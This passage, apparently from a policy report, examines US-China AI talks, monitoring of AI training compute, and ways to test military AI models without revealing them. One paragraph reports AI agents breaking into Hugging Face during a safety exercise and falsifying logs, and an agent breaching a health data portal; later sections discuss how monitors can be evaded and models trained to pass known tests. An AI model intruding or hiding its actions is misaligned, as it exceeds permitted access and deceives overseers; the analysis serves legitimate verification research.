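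The call would be more believable if the caller had to say which machines the program had entered. If an attacker would disclose this in only 10% of cases, and the owner of a runaway program in 90%, a call that included it would raise the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to 90%. However, this is also the information an army most wants to keep secret.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

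### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Chinese government called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive", but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch. Washington sent technical experts, and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American summary. This is the clearest statement about military AI that the two governments have put in writing, but it covers only the decision to fire, not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into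 these warning and advisory systems. Sheena Greitens, interviewing the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz for the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, asked whether such promises are credible or merely tactical, given how hard it is to verify any use of AI in nuclear command.

The talks then lapsed. China raised AI as a subject for cooperation when Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but nothing followed, according to CNAS (2026). In May 2026 the two presidents agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Anthropic had released its Mythos model a month earlier, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing.

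Each government published its own text of the details when Xi visited Washington in September. The Chinese wording below is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American is from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
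| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

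The texts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because "artificial" sounds fake to him, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". This probably makes no practical difference as long as both terms cover the same systems. A separate Chinese summary of the leaders' meeting says that AI "must be kept under human control", a statement that does not appear in the American passage on the dialogue.

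Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already held the first session during trade talks that week, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the second session was due on 27 November. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. By 10 November, he also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

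He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are economic officials, and the dialogue is part of their trade consultations. Like the nuclear exchanges of the 1990s, it may not include the people who design weapons. The two militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese announcement does not connect it with AI.

### What the incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other, and probably hire technical staff. Triolo expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

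Such cases have already happened elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would spare officials a large number of reports, but a warning sent after the hospital had shut down would come too late to protect its patients. Triolo's lower threshold would allow a warning when an agent had entered the network but not yet caused such harm.

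Trump immediately lowered expectations, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He suspected that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes statements from him that differ in scope. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

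If the rule requires a person for every decision, a drone that loses its radio link and chooses its own target breaks it. A looser rule that requires a person only for the launch of a major operation would let an army send hundreds of drones to search a distant area, because somebody ordered them to take off. It would also have allowed the war with Iran, however quickly software selected the targets, and would give the United States little reason to change its plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command.

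The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's official account, reports that Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It contains nothing specific about military decisions and presents his call as his own view, not a joint commitment. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but that same week he also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

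Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since China has publicly taken a similar position for some time. Asked in March about American pressure on AI companies to allow unrestricted military use, its defence ministry said that humans must control all relevant weapon systems (Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026)). But there is no written text for a Chinese officer to obey or an American official to cite in a complaint. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

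Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did agree to a written declaration that day, together with Vladimir Putin. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. The declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would have to comply with it.

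### Why Lonergan does not call this arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures. They do not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan would judge them by whether they make accidental escalation less likely, so a channel can succeed even if neither army gives up any weapons.

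A government that promises to report accidents decides for itself what to report, and it doesn't have to arrange access for inspectors or show them its software. This also helps explain why the two governments could agree so easily. However, neither government can tell whether the other's report is honest or incomplete.

Lonergan wrote two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule Bessent described afterwards, that people must take part in military decisions, fits the category less well. It restricts how a weapon can be used, so its content is arms control, but it has no written text and no agreed way to check compliance. Some bans have lasted without inspectors, including the one on poison gas, but soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas, whereas they cannot see whether an enemy officer approved a strike. Engineers have proposed ways to prove that an officer did, which depend on testing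 secret software without revealing it.

### Trachtenberg's case against negotiating

David Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, doubts that negotiations with China or Russia can produce anything useful. His *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) is about nuclear weapons, but the argument applies to AI too. He argues that American officials want stability, meaning the present international order, while China and Russia want to replace that order and so will not accept limits on the forces they need to do it. He thinks agreements are worthless between the enemies that need them, although countries such as the United States and Britain can easily reach agreements they do not need.

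Trachtenberg's main example is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. American officials expected the Soviet Union to stop adding offensive missiles once its targets were undefended, but its largest build-up came afterwards. He concludes that Moscow wanted the treaty mainly to hold back American technology. Trump's remark about China wanting to stop American progress reflects the same suspicion.

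The argument would rule out agreements that enemies have in fact made. Russia and Ukraine had no common idea of a stable order in 2022, yet they inspected grain ships together for almost a year because each wanted something from the deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, enemies need only a bargain that leaves each better off than arming would. Trachtenberg is more convincing when he warns against assuming that the other side fears what Washington fears. If Chinese commanders expect AI to help them win a war over Taiwan, they may value a limit on it much less than American officials expect.

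Trachtenberg accepts talks as long as they don't become negotiations, although he expects them to expose more disagreements than they resolve. One answer from those who favour talking to China on AI is that the two governments could warn each other, which requires only that neither wants to start a war by accident. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still sees value in each government learning what risks the other faces.

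The other argument for talks is that Americans can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has failed. Without them, she said, Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This gives the Chinese delegation an equally good reason to say little. A channel for reporting accidents would suffer most, since every honest report reveals a weakness.

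### The military AI summits and the UN

Wider talks have bound the two countries even less. Since 2023, governments have held summits on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China both endorsed the general statement from the first summit, in The Hague, but declined to join the declaration at the 2026 summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The head of the Chinese delegation nevertheless told that summit that relevant weapons must always remain under human control and that states should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage.

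States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional arms. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026. In July, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a global convention was unlikely in the short term and that governments and companies should turn to practical talks instead (Yang, in *'Machine warfare is coming'*).

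## Monitoring the chips used to train AI

Several researchers propose that rivals warn each other of AI incidents and also declare how much compute they use to train new models, because the other side could check at least part of the compute figure. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, housed in big buildings that need a lot of power.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes what such an agreement between the United States and China might require. Each side would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute, and would forbid larger runs that were not declared and monitored. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records that reveal any later changes. A secretariat under both governments would compare these records with lists of chips, and ask for access if the two did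 not match. Both sides could still train larger models, and each would only get advance warning of the other's runs.

Daley thinks rival governments would want chip monitoring only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expects the first very powerful AI to decide the contest would rather hide its training run, so the country in the lead would have little reason to join. Trump's refusal to slow AI development while America is ahead suggests that the US government may already think this way.

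### How many chips a large run needs

The EU's AI Act and an American executive order of 2023 both used compute thresholds, as Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and the run needs

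10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A training run that takes 29 days with 100,000 chips would take almost eight years with 1,000. Exempting small data centres may still be unsafe, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Twenty exempt sites with 5,000 chips each could together finish the run in the same 29 days.

Training software to recognise vehicles in drone images takes far less computing power. An army that trains it on eight chips for two weeks uses 112 chip-days, about one 26,000th of the threshold, and a small chip in each drone can then run the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Monitoring only activities of that size would miss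 the guidance software in a Hornet drone. It could cover the training of general models like the one that supports Maven, and perhaps a cyber campaign that runs agents on thousands of chips.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control was never designed to limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, favours limits but concedes that a cap on training compute would not stop progress through better data and algorithms. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more compute on each answer, without any new training run. He defends the threshold only as a warning sign that states can observe for now. This defence is reasonable, but it means the agreement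 would serve a modest purpose for a limited time.

### Four ways to cheat and six ways to check

According to Baker and colleagues, a state could cheat in four ways. It could lie about what a declared run did, honestly declare a run that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, use a known data centre for an undeclared run, or build a secret data centre. A sensible cheat would choose whichever method is hardest to detect, so if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of secret data centres, the whole system would be only about 30% effective.

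Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect all four forms of cheating.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip runs only approved system software and signs records of its work | States may not trust the supplier, and current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
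| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors compare the site's total activity with what the operator declared | Needs separate trusted computers and more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, intercepts and hackers | Hard to prove the findings to anyone else |

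Several weak layers can add up to a strong system if they fail independently. If each of the six layers caught only 40% of violations, together they would catch 95%. But their failures may well coincide. A government that trains a model at a secret military site with loyal staff would evade the chip records, the taps, the meters and probably the interviews at once, leaving its rival to rely on intelligence.

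### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips more closely than buildings. Most of the world's tens of thousands of data centres contain no AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. The millions of chips already in use are harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them.

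The table shows how long Scher and Thiergart expected the main methods to take when they wrote in November 2024.

| Method | What it can show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Where the declared chips should be | Under a year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Whether the chips are there | Under a year |
| Satellite images | New data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure, but not which data centres contain AI chips | Under a year |
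| Joint control of data centre exits | Whether anyone removes chips | Under two years |
| Timed signals between chips and distant servers | The rough location of each chip | Two to four years |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with the chip | What the chip is doing | One to two years to develop, and a year to produce and install |
| The same functions inside new AI chips | The same, possibly with better security | Three to five years |

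The timed signals work because a chip can delay its answer but cannot send it faster than light. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could move the chip and have another computer answer in its place.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) treats physical inspection as usable now but finds that methods of proving how a developer trained a model still need research. It also warns that strong protection against physical tampering could take several years, which suggests the shortest estimates for sealed processors were too optimistic.

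Confidential computing is a form of chip security in which two parties send encrypted data to a chip that will run only a program both have approved. The chip returns the result with an attestation, a signed statement of which software it ran. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. The partners in that pilot wanted it to work, but a hostile government with the chips in its own building could attack them for months, and Baker and colleagues doubt that existing versions would withstand this.

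Scher and Thiergart also favour a much simpler method, in which operators divide their chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips exchange data quickly within a group but slowly with everything outside it. The slow link can carry text answers to users, but not the constant updates that groups would have to exchange to train a model together. A single group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. However, the limit would also obstruct permitted work with images and video, and a training method that needs less communication could defeat it.

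### What meters and records can prove

An operator with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. A secret training run of 10^26 operations would take 8% of them, so the operator has to account for more than 92% of its chip time to show that no such run took place. With a million chips, it has to account for more than 99%.

Power meters are attractive because they reveal no code, but they give only a total. In simplified form,

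P = P₀ + eF

The power that a meter shows depends on the power used for cooling and other overheads, the energy per operation and the number of operations per second. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines an inspector who trusts the meter but sees none of these three quantities. The operator controls them all, for example by changing the chips' clock speed or the precision of the numbers they process. If the operator can do its declared work with 10% less power than the inspector expects, a site with 100,000 chips could hide about 3.7 million chip-days of computing a year, enough for a secret training run. A meter also cannot show that the declared work took place.

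Inspectors can check a developer's record of a training run by repeating part of the run. During training, the developer saves copies of the model weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next. If 8% of the site's chip time went to a secret run, 40 checks of random chips at random moments would have a 96% chance of hitting it at least once. This assumes that every check exposes a false record and that the operator cannot predict where the inspector will look.

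But the inspector needs the developer's code, data and model weights to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating it in a data centre that both governments trust to reveal only whether the records match. They call that "a tall order" because it might need new hardware or extremely strict security.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes avoiding this with equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. In the working paper's design, the operator keeps the recorded data and gives the inspector only signed hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The operator therefore cannot rewrite a record after learning which one the inspector wants to check. Several different computers then repeat the calculation, so neither side has to trust any single chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without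 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would capture all the traffic entering or leaving a group of chips. The design is still schematic, and the most obvious way for a state to cheat would be to use a cable that bypasses the gateway.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. They matter most for violations that need few chips, which include much of AI research, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The paper recommends anonymous channels and strong incentives for people who report secret projects. It also recommends that leaders encourage such reports at every level of command, but a government that ordered the secret project seems unlikely to do this.

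### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is less confident. An inspector who receives only signed totals of chip use can still see when a laboratory runs its experiments and, from gaps in the totals, how often its equipment fails. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases, these totals may show how fast a country could expand its military computing in a crisis.

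Daley argues that this sets off a cycle. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it provides, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter proof, as Frank Gaffney hoped they would with nuclear testing. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, so it restricts its data again. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also lets them learn more from whatever data they receive, so a better monitoring system can reduce the chance of an agreement.

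In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lowers both the minimum access needed to detect cheating and the maximum that the inspected state can tolerate. Daley expects the second effect to be serious but measures neither, so the cycle he warns of is plausible but not established. The cycle applies mainly to access that the inspected state has to grant. Satellites need no permission, as under SALT I, but they can show only a data centre, not what its chips are calculating.

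Daley's main remedy is filterability, his term for the idea that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much an inspector could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data. Daley cites a study of minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He cautions that the study does not show a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state, and no filter can control what a rival's spies add to the data.

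He also wants experts to test claims about possible cheating before politicians use them to block an agreement. The experts would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who pays them, let others repeat the tests, and publish how uncertain their results are. A panel with security clearance could examine methods that would help cheaters, and release only its conclusions. Testing would help with honest disagreements, but it would do little about officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons, since they can reject the panel too.

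Speed is equally important, because news of a violation comes too late to prevent it once a developer has trained and copied the model. Daley therefore wants chips that report during a training run, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection and can escalate to loss of market access.

### What war would change

A data centre that trains or runs an enemy's military AI is an obvious target. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use declarations of chip ownership to choose targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection would reduce the danger. But those two countries were at peace, and each could have destroyed the other in return. A state that its enemy is already bombing can't rely on either peace or deterrence,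 as Iran's distrust of nuclear inspectors shows.

The location of a very large data centre is rarely secret, since its construction is visible to satellites. An enemy gains more from learning which buildings contain the best chips, where the power enters and which site trains military models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give Washington and Beijing all such information unfiltered. Each government could then reach its own conclusions in peacetime, but if they went to war, each would already have a detailed list of targets.

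Some of the proposed controls would become weapons in a war. Finke describes schemes in which each member of an agreement holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop their work by withholding it. An enemy would withhold its key on the first day of a war. A government that considers war possible would therefore refuse such a scheme or secretly prepare a way around it. Pakistan had a similar fear about American nuclear locks, which it suspected contained a hidden switch.

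Methods that rely on people would also work less well in wartime. An engineer who tells an enemy inspector about a secret military data centre could be charged with treason, even if the agreement had promised whistleblowers protection in peacetime. Penalties would be much weaker too, because countries at war have usually stopped trading with each other and can hardly threaten to cut off market access.

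If the warring states allowed sites to close to inspectors after a strike, data centres would have to reopen to them quickly, because 100,000 undamaged chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. Completing the same run in a week would take more than 400,000 chips. The two sides could set a shorter closure for larger sites, or let sealed recorders keep working while inspectors are away, provided that the power stays on.

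Either side could also leave the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre so far is about four months. In peacetime this gives the other members time to react. But a government at war might ignore the notice period, because it would care less about its reputation for keeping agreements than about the fighting.

Models that already exist are the largest gap in chip monitoring, because limits on new training runs do not affect them. An army that has a capable general model when war breaks out can copy it to other sites and adapt it for military work with a small fraction of the original compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips with the right security features could keep a model encrypted so that only other monitored chips could run it. Armies would probably resist this for any system they need near the front,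 where a connection to a monitored data centre may fail. Testing a finished military model without revealing it is a separate problem.

The two neighbouring states at war in the first section may not have 100,000 AI chips between them. They would more likely rent computing power abroad or adapt models that others had trained. The countries that host the chips could then monitor how both armies use them, so neither army would have to open its military sites to the other. A host could refuse to carry out unusually large training runs for either army, or report such runs to both. However, it could not monitor a model that an army had downloaded to its own computers, and it might favour one side.

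## Testing a secret weapon's software without revealing it

A country that hosts an army's chips can report how much compute the army used, but not whether the finished model would attack a hospital. Somebody has to test the model to find that out. Suppose the two neighbouring states at war agree that an AI targeting system must not select hospitals and must not strike without a person's approval. Each wants proof from the other, and neither will show the enemy its software. They could proceed in five steps:

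1. The two sides define the rule precisely enough to test it.
2. Each army deposits a cryptographic fingerprint of its model weights.
3. A sealed computer runs tests that both sides helped to choose, and reports only pass or fail.
4. Weapons in service prove that they run the tested model.
5. Each army keeps a sealed record of every attack, which inspectors can ask to see later.

Engineers have tried several of these tools separately, mostly on nuclear warheads and commercial AI models.

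### Defining a hospital and an approval

"Hospital" could mean a building on an agreed list, a building marked with a red cross or red crescent, or any place where doctors treat the wounded. The list is the easiest definition to test, but a system could score perfectly on a list made in the spring and still hit a field hospital that opened in a school basement that summer. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that even perfect compliance with a technical rule doesn't guarantee that the rule achieves its purpose.

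Approval is also hard to define. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons treats a human operator's "selection" of a target as the crucial step, but Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, could not tell from the directive whether the operator has to point at each target or can just say "Go".

Vague wording can hinder an inspection even between friendly states. In 2010 Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear weapons establishment to rehearse checks on warhead dismantling. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, says the hosts' ambiguous language confused the inspectors about what one building was for. The hosts also refused to discuss how the warhead container was made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would work on it.

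The two halves of the hospital rule need different evidence. The states can test how often a model selects hospitals, but they need records to check whether an officer approved a strike, because approval happens in a command post, outside the model.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

The idea of reporting only pass or fail comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector who measures a warhead's radiation closely enough to recognise it may also learn something about its design, which was a concern even in the Black Sea Experiment. An information barrier therefore shows the inspector only whether the warhead passed.

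In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing a device to check for nuclear material without revealing the measurements. They built two prototypes to a joint design, one in each country, with a green light for nuclear material and a red light for none, according to Hoibraten (2011). At first they used radioactive cobalt in place of nuclear material. A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold, without showing the ratio, and in 2012 the team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check for hidden functions. After eight years of work, Norway and the United Kingdom still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties in using it for real inspections.

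Taking the measurement was easier than making sure both sides could trust the measuring device. The host has to be sure that the device doesn't store secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to give a passing result. Inspectors have seldom checked their equipment this thoroughly. Under New START, they mainly confirmed that their neutron detectors responded to a test source and hardly examined the software for tampering, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024).

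One solution is to inspect the weapon with a device that has no software. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a barrier from about 500 simple electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object and arrive within two agreed time windows, then shows the totals on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps the inspector from working out the object's design from the totals.

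The inspector compares the totals with those from a "golden copy", a warhead known to be genuine, for instance because the inspector picked it at random from the missiles in service. In the experiment, highly enriched uranium stood in for the golden copy and depleted uranium for a fake, and the device told them apart. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still swap a part in the factory or during shipping, and they have not yet worked out how to certify the detector and cables.

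This simplification isn't possible for AI, because running a modern model takes a chip with billions of transistors. Inspectors cannot reliably check even the much simpler chips in older barriers, whose parts are too small for X-ray imaging. The golden copy can still be used for AI. But an army could submit the fingerprint of a harmless model it never uses, so the inspectors should take the model from a drone they pick at random from those in service.

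### The fingerprint and the sealed test

The fingerprint is a hash of the model weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Each army would deposit its hash in a neutral country before learning anything about the tests, so that it could not adapt the model to them.

The tests have to stay secret too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to behave safely only on those questions. Test images supplied by the enemy might also show where its hospitals are. So the computer has to hide the model from the testers and the tests from the model's owner.

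In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without revealing its software. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, supplied questions that no model had processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

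Before sending anything secret, each side checks what the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into every chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of all the software it has loaded. Each side also sends the chip a fresh random number to include, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If the hash matches the software that both sides agreed on, they upload the model and the questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they chose. The operator then shuts the enclave down.

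The method has developed quickly. In the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute, the partners tested GPT-2, a small, outdated model, on five rows of data. But the new test still depended heavily on Google's goodwill. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not confirm that this code was unable to leak the questions, and accepted this. Google also owned the computers and ran the service that verified the attestation. A research institute can accept these conditions because Google has a reputation to protect, but an army would be unlikely to accept them if the enemy owned the computers.

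AVERI's staff also read and judged the model's answers. Two armies would want the enclave to do the scoring instead. This should be easier with images, because the testers know in advance which buildings are hospitals.

Trask and colleagues cite a figure from Nvidia, which makes the chip, that confidential computing slows it by less than 5%. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that answers on the same type of chip took 21% longer with a model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 27% longer with one of 30 billion. They had switched off Secure Boot, which blocks altered system software at start-up, so their results don't show how well the system resists attack.

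An army would care far more about who holds the computer than about how fast it is, since Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a hostile government. If the seal failed, the testers would need new images to replace any that leaked, but an enemy who obtained the weights could study the weapon and learn how to fool it. The armies would probably want to guard the computer jointly in the neutral country and destroy it afterwards.

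### Proofs that need no sealed chip

The army could also keep its model on its own computers and prove mathematically that the answers came from it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Physicists have adapted the idea to warheads, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that compared two objects without recording their design. For an AI model, the owner first publishes a hash of the weights and then sends a proof with each answer, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

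Until recently such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that took about 44 minutes per token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) for a 7-billion-parameter model. The specialised system zkLLM needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer system, FlashProve, can handle a 400-billion-parameter model. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), producing a proof takes about 72 times as long as doing the same work without one.

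FlashProve is fast enough for testing. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, gives FlashProve's speed as 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use. At that rate, a model that uses 10 billion parameters at a time would need about 6 seconds to prove a test of 1,000 tokens, and 3,000 such tests would take under five hours on one chip. A drone that had to prove every decision in flight would be much too slow. Both systems are also made for language models, so engineers would have to adapt them to software that recognises objects in images.

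*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a shortcut that takes milliseconds because it checks only a random part of the calculation. However, its proofs reveal some of the model's weights, which an army would not accept.

| Method | Largest model in the trials above | Extra cost | Main weakness between enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size not public) | From under 5% to about 27% | Both sides must trust the chip's makers and whoever guards it |
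| Zero-knowledge proof | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the normal time | The army sees the test images |
| Random partial check | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds | Reveals some of the weights |

The army sees the test images because it runs the model itself. It can't use them to cheat in the same round, since it has already deposited the hash of its weights, but the testers need new images for every later version. FlashProve proves the answers of a simplified copy of the model with rounded weights, so the army would have to install that exact copy in its weapons. A proof shows only that the answers came from the weights behind the deposited hash, not that the army uses those weights in the war.

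### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Suppose the system passes 3,000 tests without selecting a hospital once. If p is its chance of a violation in any one test, the chance of 3,000 clean results is

(1 − p)^3000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the two sides can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. There could still be up to about 10 violations in 10,000 uses. At the pace of the first day of the American war with Iran, an army would reach 10,000 strikes in ten days. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests.

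The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the testers chose ordinary battlefield scenes and only 1% of them contained a hospital, just 30 tests would be relevant to hospitals, and the limit would be close to 1 in 10. The limit would be the same if all 3,000 images showed hospitals, but there were only 30 different hospitals, each shown from many angles, and the system recognised each one either from every angle or from none.

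The agreement should also count failed attempts. A system that violates the rule once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing, but if the army could submit it ten times, with new tests each time, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%.

Each side also has a reason to misuse the test. The images have to include real military targets that the system must find, because otherwise a system that never selects anything would pass. But the enemy could slip in pictures of its own tanks under a new kind of camouflage net. If the system only had to leave everything in the pictures alone to pass, the enemy would learn from a pass that the net works. The neutral country would have to look through the images first, and the enclave should give one result for the whole set. Limiting the number of tests would also help, since the enemy can learn a good deal from twenty pass-or-fail results on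 slightly different sets.

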